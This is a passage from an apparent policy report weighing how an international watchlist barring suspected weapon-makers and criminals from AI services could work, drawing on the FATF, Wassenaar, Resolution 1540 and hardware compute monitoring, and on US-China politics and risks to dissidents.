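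The third difficulty is that the penalty would not affect all countries equally. The FATF has influence because almost every country needs foreign banks. In an AI version, chip sellers and cloud companies might treat customers from a deficient country as riskier. This would worry Vietnam, which the FATF warned in October about its slow progress, according to FIN-FSA's *International cooperation*. It would worry China less, since China has its own models, and would hardly worry the United States. The pressure also doesn't work on a government that has already lost most of its access. North Korea has been on the FATF's black list for years, yet it stole $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange ByBit in February 2025, according to FATF (2025).

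Strict enforcement can also hurt people who are not on the list. De Koker describes "de-risking", in which banks drop whole groups of customers, such as charities and money-transfer firms, rather than manage the risk they pose. An AI company facing fines for serving a listed person might similarly cut off every biologist in a small country.

### Export lists and notices of refusal

The Wassenaar Arrangement coordinates export controls on conventional arms and on dual-use goods, which have civilian and military uses. It began in 1996 and has 42 member states, including the United States, Russia, Japan and most of Europe. China is not a member, and neither is Taiwan, which makes most of the world's most advanced chips. The members agree by consensus on lists of goods, software and technology. Each member writes the lists into its own law and decides for itself whether to license an export.

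Members share the names of buyers through refusal notices rather than through these lists. When a member refuses a licence to export one of the more sensitive dual-use items to a non-member, it tells the others, preferably within 30 days and at most within 60. The notice identifies the goods, the intended recipient and the reason for the refusal. Another member may still approve the same sale, but it must tell the others if it does so within three years of the refusal.

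A similar exchange could be useful for AI. If the British government stopped a company from serving a laboratory, it could alert other governments before the laboratory applied elsewhere. Each government would remain free to make its own decision. That would make the arrangement easier to join, but one lenient government could undo the refusal. Sixty days would also be far too long, because a refused customer can open an account with another AI company the same day, whereas an exporter may need months to ship a machine tool.

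Wassenaar's members have found software harder to control than machinery. In 2013 they added "intrusion software", which breaks into computers, to their controls. Security researchers complained that the wording also covered the tools and information they exchange to fix flaws, and in 2017 the members added exemptions for that work. An AI rule would face the same problem with a model that can both find a flaw and repair it. The lists also exempt software released without restrictions on sharing it, so they would probably leave out many open-weight models.

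Because the arrangement works by consensus, Russia, which remained a member after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, could block additions to lists that Western governments were using against its arms industry. In 2024 the United States, Britain, Japan and several other members put similar controls on quantum computers and some advanced chipmaking equipment into their national laws without waiting for agreement. This kept the controls up to date among friendly countries, but the common list no longer matched what its main users controlled. Members also have to assume that Russia will see any refusal notice they circulate. The FATF dealt with the same problem by suspending Russia's membership in February 2023.

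A worldwide AI watchlist would need China inside the arrangement, and China could then do what Russia has done.

### A binding duty without a list

Resolution 1540, which the Security Council adopted in April 2004, binds every UN member, so it does not depend on states choosing to join. It followed the exposure of a network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, which had helped Iran, Libya and North Korea with their nuclear programmes. States must secure the materials for making nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, control exports, and outlaw attempts by non-state actors to obtain such weapons. A non-state actor is anyone not acting under the lawful authority of a state.

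The resolution names nobody, and each state decides which laws are "appropriate" and "effective" and whom to investigate under them. States had six months to send a first report on what they had done, and more than 180 have now sent one, some years late. A committee of the fifteen Council members, with a small group of experts, compares the reports with a long checklist and puts states that need help in touch with those that offer it. It doesn't investigate suspected breaches or punish anyone.

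UN Security Council Resolution 1540 might already cover some AI models. It requires export controls on "related materials", a term that includes technology on a state's own control list that someone could use to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. If a government listed a model for designing viruses, it would arguably have a duty under the resolution to keep that model from terrorists. Other governments would not have to list the model, however, and the resolution does not cover hacking unless it helps someone obtain one of these weapons.

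The most useful part of Resolution 1540 for AI is its legal form, because the Security Council can impose a duty on states without waiting for 193 governments to ratify a treaty. But a new resolution of this kind would not cover military laboratories if it copied Resolution 1540's definition of a non-state actor.

Self-reporting is the other weakness. A state can truthfully report that it has a law against helping terrorists even if nobody enforces it, and the FATF's evaluations suggest that this happens often. The Council sometimes appoints independent experts to look for breaches, but a permanent member can veto the renewal of their mandate. The panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea closed in 2024 after Russia did this.

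### What an inspector could see

Large data centres are hard to hide because they draw a lot of power, give off heat that infrared cameras can detect, and contain chips that only a few companies can make. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveys 20 ways to monitor, verify or enforce AI rules through hardware and the companies that supply it. Its ratings of these methods vary widely and come from published studies and one author's judgement.

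| Readiness | What Ansari puts there |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Site inspections, cloud companies' usage records, rough estimates from power use, analysis of trade data, refusal of cloud customers, export controls, reporting of large training runs |
| Near-term | Customer checks for compute, chip registers, location checks by software, limits on the size of clusters |
| Needs research | Tamper-resistant counters on chips, proof of how a developer trained a model, chips that stop working without a licence |
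| Speculative | Training that starts only if several governments approve it cryptographically, chips with built-in limits on networking |

The usable methods work best when the customer cooperates. In one study, software used signs such as power use and network traffic to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. Nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work. A customer can also split up the work to stay below a reporting threshold. Training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, took about 5.8 × 10²³ operations, which a developer could in theory divide into 58 runs of 10²², each too small to report if the threshold were higher than that.

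The location checks in Belfield's plan are more promising because they depend on physics. A server sends a chip a coded question and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds to travel each way, so the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away but can't make it seem nearer. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

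A treaty between rivals would rely most on the methods that need research, since neither side would trust the other's reports. Ansari cites estimates that mechanisms built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that the new chips would take another four years to spread. If work began now, these chips would be in wide use between about 2032 and 2034. Governments can impose such designs only while a few manufacturers make all the best chips, and in Ansari's scenarios that control weakens by about 2032 at the earliest and 2036 at the latest. Chips already in use would not have the new features.

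No chip can be perfectly safe from a government that has it in a laboratory. Ansari therefore proposes a lower standard, which is that tampering should leave evidence an inspector can find. A state could defeat the controls on a few chips by tampering with them, but doing it to thousands would be very expensive. Ansari sees a more serious threat in a hidden flaw inserted into every chip at the factory.

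Copied model weights are much harder to inspect than nuclear material. Nuclear accounting works because uranium taken from a store is missing from it, but a copied model is still on the original server. Frontier models can take up terabytes, which gives a company some chance of noticing a theft as it happens, though developers who publish their weights give up that chance. Once a copy has been made, an inspector who visits every declared data centre may never find it.

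The company's logs may be the only record of individual queries that an outsider could examine, and reading them would reveal what people had asked. Secure areas inside chips might eventually let a company prove something about its processing without showing the data, but Ansari lists this among the methods that need research. The survey also finds that almost nobody has studied how hardware could be used to govern the use of finished models, as opposed to their training.

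A regulator could test whether a company refuses listed customers, and it wouldn't need to read queries to do so. It could add invented names to the list, try to open accounts under them with test documents, and record which companies object and how quickly. It could also ask when each company last updated its copy of the list and examine a sample of alerts. These are ordinary supervisory checks that don't require new chips. Like the company's own check, they would miss a listed person who used a friend's account.

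Someone would still have to supervise the national regulator. Most governments would not let a foreign inspector search their companies' customer records, but they might let visiting evaluators watch the regulator's tests or see the results. The FATF already evaluates bank supervisors in a broadly similar way.

### What one list in every country would take

| Arrangement | How it sets rules | How it finds breaches | How it responds | What it would need for one AI watchlist |
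|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | A treaty and an agreement with each state | Declarations and inspections | The Board can refer a state to the Security Council | A new treaty that includes the United States and China, and access to companies' screening records |
| FATF | Standards that states put into national law | Evaluation by other countries | Public lists, which make foreign banks more cautious | A body to supply the names, faster evaluations, and a penalty that the main AI powers would feel |
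| Wassenaar Arrangement | Lists of goods agreed by consensus | Members' own notices, with no inspections | Each member decides | China's membership, a list of people, and a duty to respect other members' refusals |
| Resolution 1540 | A binding Security Council decision | States' own reports | Advice and help, unless the Council agrees to do more | A committee to choose names, independent checks, and no veto from a permanent member |

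The Wassenaar Arrangement would have to change the most, because its basic principle is that each member state decides for itself. An agency for AI modelled on the IAEA would be the most intrusive option and would take the longest to negotiate. Its inspectors would be better suited to enforcing limits on training than to checking a list of customers.

A combination of the other two comes closer. The Security Council could create the duty and supply the names, and a body like the FATF could check whether governments made their companies comply. This arrangement already applies to people the Council has named over North Korea's weapons programmes. After more than a decade, the FATF found that only 16% of countries were enforcing it with substantial or high effectiveness.

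That figure may be too pessimistic for AI. It weights all countries equally, but a handful of them have nearly all the frontier developers. If those countries enforced the list well, it would cover most accounts on the best closed models. Resellers, smaller cloud companies and services that host open-weight models could still set up wherever enforcement was weakest, as sanctions evaders already do with front companies. Reaching them would require either good supervision in many more countries or developers that checked whom their resellers served.

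Delay would remain a problem even where enforcement was good. Some countries must pass a national measure before a UN listing binds their banks, and a listed person can move money in the meantime. For AI, governments could agree in advance that each new listing would take effect automatically in national law, and that companies would download the list directly from the body that kept it. Removals would take effect just as quickly. But governments would give up the chance to examine a name before their own companies had to act on it, and given the Kadi judgments, European courts would probably insist on reviewing the evidence afterwards.

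## Why states have not agreed

A shared list would need the consent of the United States and China, and each has reasons to withhold it. Governments are interested in AI, which came up in 128 of 194 statements at the UN General Assembly's general debate in September 2026, compared with five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation. But they disagree about who should control the technology and whom to keep away from it.

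### Control of access is a source of power

On 22 September 2026, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. He said the Department of Justice would monitor the technology instead, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had taken the same position at the Security Council a year earlier, as Klare (2025) reported in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. Kratsios repeated it in New Delhi in February 2026, warning against "bureaucracies and centralised control", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

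The administration has been willing to control AI by itself. On 25 June, while its restrictions on Anthropic's two models still shut out foreign users, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg spoke at a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains. He urged other governments not to try to build the whole supply chain at home, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). A government whose banks had lost access to a model two weeks earlier might well have decided that it should try.

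Washington can now refuse a foreign customer without disclosing its reasons, and restore access on its own terms. An international list would take away some of this power. A committee would ask for the reasons, and might propose names that Washington would prefer to leave off. A week after his UN speech, Trump explained his reluctance to work with China on AI by saying, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

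He said this on 29 September, the day he signed a voluntary accord with the heads of American AI companies. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, xAI founder Elon Musk, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and Jensen Huang, who then ran the chipmaker Nvidia. The companies promised strong internal controls, an independent auditor to test them, and a board committee at each company to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that about ten people would oversee it. It is not legally enforceable, though its text allows the steps to become law later, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge*.

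Some of the companies were already doing some of what they promised, and the promises don't specify who may use a model. In June the administration had used a legal order to control access, but in September it accepted promises about safety. The accord might eventually help a watchlist, because an auditor who examines a company's internal controls could also examine how it screens customers. However, a law would first have to specify whom the company must refuse.

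A good answer to Trump's question about why a leader should cooperate is that the American lead gives Washington much less power over a lone criminal than over companies and allied governments. A criminal refused by an American company can switch to a Chinese model, and only an agreement with Beijing could make Chinese companies refuse him too. For this kind of user, the United States would probably gain more from a shared list than it gave up. A shared list would not help with the Chinese military laboratories that worried the Commerce Department in June, because Beijing would never agree to list them.

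American policy has also changed before. The Bush administration, which had little affection for the UN, asked the Security Council in 2003 for what became Resolution 1540. In March 2024 the United States led the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, and China joined the co-sponsors at the last minute, according to The Business Standard's *China prepares UN resolution to tap AI for good*. The resolution was non-binding, so Washington gave up little by supporting it. But Kratsios gave his speech to the Security Council only eighteen months later, and a future administration could move just as far in the other direction.

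### Each government has its own suspects

On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026) reported that in talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique.

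Developers commonly use distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. The practice isn't in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models. The fraudulent accounts that Anthropic described are harder to defend. Sources also disagree about how much distillation matters. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

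If the United States nominated the six companies for a shared list, Beijing would have to order Chinese cloud providers to stop serving some of China's leading AI developers over conduct that Beijing has defended. Alibaba is itself a large cloud provider, so it would have to stop serving its own model developers.

China could make equally unwelcome nominations. In April 2025, police in Harbin offered rewards for three alleged employees of the US National Security Agency, whom they accused of hacking the Asian Winter Games. The agency's director now decides which American models count as "covered frontier models". The US government is very unlikely to tell OpenAI to refuse the agency's staff at the request of Harbin's police.

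Neither government could accept the other's nominations in cases like these. Better evidence wouldn't help much, because the suspects work for the state or for companies that the state wants to succeed.

The UN has had a similar problem with terrorism. India proposed a comprehensive convention against it in 1996, but governments still have not agreed on one. They disagree about whether the definition of terrorism should cover people fighting a foreign occupation, and how it should treat the actions of national armies.

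States have worked around the lack of an agreed definition of terrorism by banning particular acts, such as hijacking and hostage-taking, in separate treaties. The Security Council's committee on Al-Qaida and ISIL has also put hundreds of people on its sanctions list without one, since every member regards those two groups as enemies.

An AI list would have no common enemy of that kind, but it could start from acts that states have already banned. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its members to develop or produce biological weapons, and requires them to prevent anyone on their territory from doing so. The United States, China and Russia are all members. Someone who asks a model for help with such a weapon is therefore attempting something that all three have promised to prevent. They have no comparable treaty on distillation.

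Even on biology, states that agree an act is wrong may disagree about whom to suspect of it. In 2022 Russia asked the Security Council to investigate its claim that the United States was supporting military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories. Only China voted with Russia, and the proposal failed. If a shared AI watchlist had existed, Russia could have nominated the scientists in those laboratories.

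### Rival forums

China launched its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in Shanghai in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries, most of them low- or middle-income, according to *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026). Most rich countries and most developing countries stayed out. Even if all 29 signatories belonged to the bloc of 134 developing countries that negotiates together at the UN, they would make up less than a quarter of it.

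WAICO emphasises development and technology transfer. Two months before its launch, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) found the organisation's functions still unclear, and expected China to use it to build agreement among members before taking a common position to the UN. If so, WAICO would serve more to prepare for UN negotiations than to replace the UN.

China's official position is much friendlier to the UN than the American one. China's 2025 action plan on AI governance calls the UN the "main channel". When states discussed AI at the UN in September 2025, China supported a global framework and only the United States pushed back, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reported that China does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework.

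The Carnegie Endowment suggests that China supports UN governance of AI because Beijing increasingly believes it can control the UN. This support has also constrained China little so far, because neither UN body on AI can restrict a Chinese company and China has a veto in the Security Council. A stronger test of China's support would be whether Beijing let an outside committee tell Alibaba to refuse a customer.

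The Western forums, including the G7, leave China out. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, began work in November 2024. Its members were the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, Kenya and Singapore but not China. The network, which has since replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science", compares ways of testing models. Its members could help decide which capabilities need an access rule, but they have no particular expertise in investigating people.

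European governments take part in the Western forums but do not want to depend on the United States. The European Union's AI Act places duties on the developers of general-purpose models. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* reports that four EU members on the Security Council made a joint statement on AI and security in December 2025, which recognised the benefits of AI and the risks of using it irresponsibly.

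According to 정 (2026), in *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다*, President Macron told the General Assembly on 22 September that nobody wanted to be a vassal of the great powers, and proposed that countries pool money and compute to develop an advanced open-source model. This proposal is hard to reconcile with France's warning to the Security Council the next day about weapons expertise. If the shared model were as capable as the best closed ones, anyone on a watchlist could download it.

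Rival forums could share names without merging. The FATF's standards on bank customers reach most of the world through separate regional bodies, and a G7 office and a WAICO office could likewise notify each other when suspected weapon-makers are refused access. They would need to agree on a form for these notices and a few categories of conduct. The main danger is that each forum first starts its own list and fills it with the other side's companies, which would make any later exchange look like a concession.

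### What developing countries want

Researchers and developers in Africa's 54 countries have fewer than 1,000 GPUs, the chips used for most AI work, according to the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, cited by Mills. Trager and colleagues propose requiring a licence for a single data centre with about that many advanced chips. Governments with so little computing power may see a new body that restricts access as a solution to a problem that other countries have.

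China proposed the General Assembly's second AI resolution, of July 2024, and more than 140 countries co-sponsored it, including the United States. The resolution called for "equal opportunities" in non-military AI and for help so that developing countries would "not be further left behind", according to the South China Morning Post's *China led resolution artificial intelligence passes United Nations General Assembly*. It also asked for a non-discriminatory business environment, which is hard to reconcile with American chip controls.

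The bloc of 134 has also long objected to economic sanctions that individual states impose without the UN's approval, and it wants a link between governments and the UN AI Panel. It would therefore probably demand a say over each listing and reject any list that the United States controlled in practice.

China has become the main sponsor of these demands. It co-chairs a UN group on AI training and skills with Zambia, according to CNIPA's *China Calls for Stronger Intl Cooperation on AI*, and promotes its open-source models there. The Centre for Asian Affairs' *Framing AI at the UN* (2026) found that Chinese diplomats present AI as an equaliser between rich and poor countries. A country that can download a capable Chinese model for free has less reason to accept supervision to get an American one.

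Developing countries don't oppose all regulation. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil, who spoke before Trump at the General Assembly, called for regulation of AI and the large technology companies. That would restrict powerful foreign companies, whereas a watchlist would restrict some of their customers. Brazil has already faced restrictions as a customer, through the chip licences in the American rule of November 2026.

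One of the better arguments for a list of names is that a rule based on location treats every laboratory in São Paulo or Kuala Lumpur as a possible smuggler. A good list would stop only the few that had diverted chips. Developing countries might accept such a list if exporters promised to serve anyone who wasn't on it, and if those who were on it got a quick hearing.

A promise to replace country rules with the watchlist would be difficult to get. The United States could accept the list and keep its country rules, leaving developing countries with two sets of restrictions instead of one. They have some experience of this with nuclear technology. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises its members' right to peaceful nuclear energy, but exporting countries set their own conditions for selling the equipment. An AI agreement would need to bind exporters as firmly as everyone else, and would probably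 need to include a supply of some chips.

### Lists and dissidents

Governments sometimes use international help against hackers to pursue their critics as well. Rights groups raised this worry throughout the negotiations on the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which Russia initiated and the General Assembly adopted on 24 December 2024. The convention covers offences such as hacking and online fraud. It also lets states ask each other for electronic evidence of any "serious crime", defined as one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Each country sets its own sentences, so a government can make criticism of its president a serious crime by raising the maximum sentence to four years.

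The negotiators added some protection by letting a state refuse to help if it has good grounds to believe that the other government is pursuing someone for their political opinions, religion or ethnic origin. Near the end of the negotiations, Iran forced votes on removing several human rights clauses and lost. Critics replied that these safeguards let a democracy refuse a request but do not stop two repressive governments from helping each other.

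Russia now wants to add a protocol. It would cover crimes including terrorism, arms trafficking, recruiting teenagers into crime, "extremist" activity, organising mass unrest online, and the unlawful use of AI, according to SecurityLab's *Нейросети и игровые чаты под прицелом ООН* (2026, in Russian). Talks are due to start in Vienna on 18 January 2027.

Some of these are serious crimes almost everywhere. But Russian courts have called Jehovah's Witnesses and the political network of the late opposition leader Alexei Navalny extremist. A protest organiser who asks a chatbot to draft a leaflet could fall under both "unrest" and "unlawful use of AI". If an AI watchlist used such a protocol's criteria, Russia could nominate the organiser.

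Russia's proposed protocol is a long way from taking effect. By 18 November 2026 the convention had 96 signatories, but only Azerbaijan, Qatar and Vietnam had ratified it. The convention needs 40 ratifications to enter into force, and it must have 60 parties before their conference can consider adopting a protocol.

Russia is much less keen on international inspection and would rather each state set its own controls. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, said a general AI ban would be practically impossible to verify and an AI counterpart of the IAEA was unlikely (Lenta.ru, *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили*, 2026, in Russian). He pointed to the secrecy of advanced research and the huge number of users. These are fair technical points. Together, Russia's two positions would also give Moscow foreign help in pursuing the people it calls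 criminals without letting foreigners inspect its laboratories.

A mandatory watchlist would be more dangerous to dissidents than the cybercrime convention in one respect. Under the convention, a police force asks for help with a particular case, and the country that receives the request can refuse. Once a name was on a mandatory list, every company in the world would have to deny that person access, and a country that considered the charge political would have no later chance to object.

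Drafters could reduce the danger of political misuse by limiting the list to a few acts, such as seeking help with a biological weapon or attacking a hospital's computers, and by excluding speech, protest and membership of a political group. Independent review would still be necessary, because a government that wanted to silence someone could accuse them of one of the listed acts. These safeguards would make the list much shorter, and some governments would lose interest in it.

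### Where rivals have agreed

The United States and China did agree, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, to set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other, as Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the administration's preferred term for AI, while Beijing called it the "AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

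Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that a week later, no public statement had explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

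Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new American rule on chip rental took effect. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without going into what it meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. In the same interview, he called Chinese models "dangerous" and said attackers were using them, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how the military agreement would work.

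None of this obliges either country to refuse anyone a service. The incident channel is the most relevant part, because officials could use it to pass on a warning about a person. If a Chinese developer noticed a group in Europe trying to make a pathogen spread more easily, Chinese officials could alert American officials the same day without any agreed list. There is no public record of such a warning so far, but a few successful ones would be better evidence for a watchlist than another joint statement.

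Experts from both sides already describe the problem in similar terms. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, had contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and MiniMax as well as European research groups. It lists misuse and crime among the most pressing risks of frontier AI and recommends that governments coordinate their reporting of incidents. Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The report leaves out military uses and doesn't represent any government, which probably made agreement easier.

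The United States and China share the strongest interest in stopping groups that no government controls. A released virus could reach Shanghai as easily as Chicago, and a ransomware gang can attack hospitals in either country. But cyberattacks are harder to agree on than biological weapons, because the two governments hack each other and some criminal hackers also work for states. Each government would want to know that a listing couldn't expose its own operations.

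In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking to help its companies. Security firms saw fewer Chinese intrusions for a while, although the decline had begun before the agreement. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise. The agreement had no inspectors, and one side thought the other was profiting from the conduct it covered, as is now the case with distillation.

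Rivals have cooperated for longer when they feared the same third party. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together through most of the Cold War to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. The Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which aims to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors. These examples make it plausible that rivals would share the names of a few AI users whom neither side wants to protect, though they don't show that they will.

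### A small club or a universal body

A universal body would have the most legitimacy, but its members would bring their disputes over terrorism, extremism and sanctions into each listing decision. The United States also rejects such a body outright, so unless its position changes, a universal list could at most be advisory.

A club of the United States and its allies would be the easiest to start. Its members already share intelligence, and most of the best closed models come from companies under American law. Some also belong to Pax Silica or have asked for "trusted partner" access, so they have a reason to join. The club's rules might also give them a vote before Washington cut off a customer, which they lacked in June. But a listed person could still use a Chinese service, and China would see the club as another attempt to contain it. WAICO would then be an obvious place for a rival list.

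A club that began with the United States and China could cover far more. It could be limited at first to non-state biological threats, and both governments could be required to approve each name. That rule would keep their own laboratories and intelligence officers off the list, which is a serious gap, but neither government would join without the rule. Other countries would have good reason to resent an arrangement in which two powers decided and everyone else complied. Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty has the same problem on a much larger scale.

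The Nuclear Suppliers Group began as a small group of rivals and later admitted a country that might have undercut it. Seven exporting countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, first met in London in 1975, the year after India tested a nuclear device. They agreed on conditions for nuclear exports without waiting for a treaty. China joined in 2004, and the group now has 48 members.

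India applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2016 and has still not been admitted. The group admits new members by consensus, and China has objected that India never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The objection has some basis in principle, but it also suits China as a rival of India.

An AI club would need to settle its entry rules before it had many members to protect. It could publish a few conditions, such as working customer checks and an independent appeals process, and admit any country that outside evaluators found had met them. The founders would have to give up their veto over new members but would keep their veto over names on the watchlist. Countries still waiting to join could at least have the right to challenge the listing of their own citizens.
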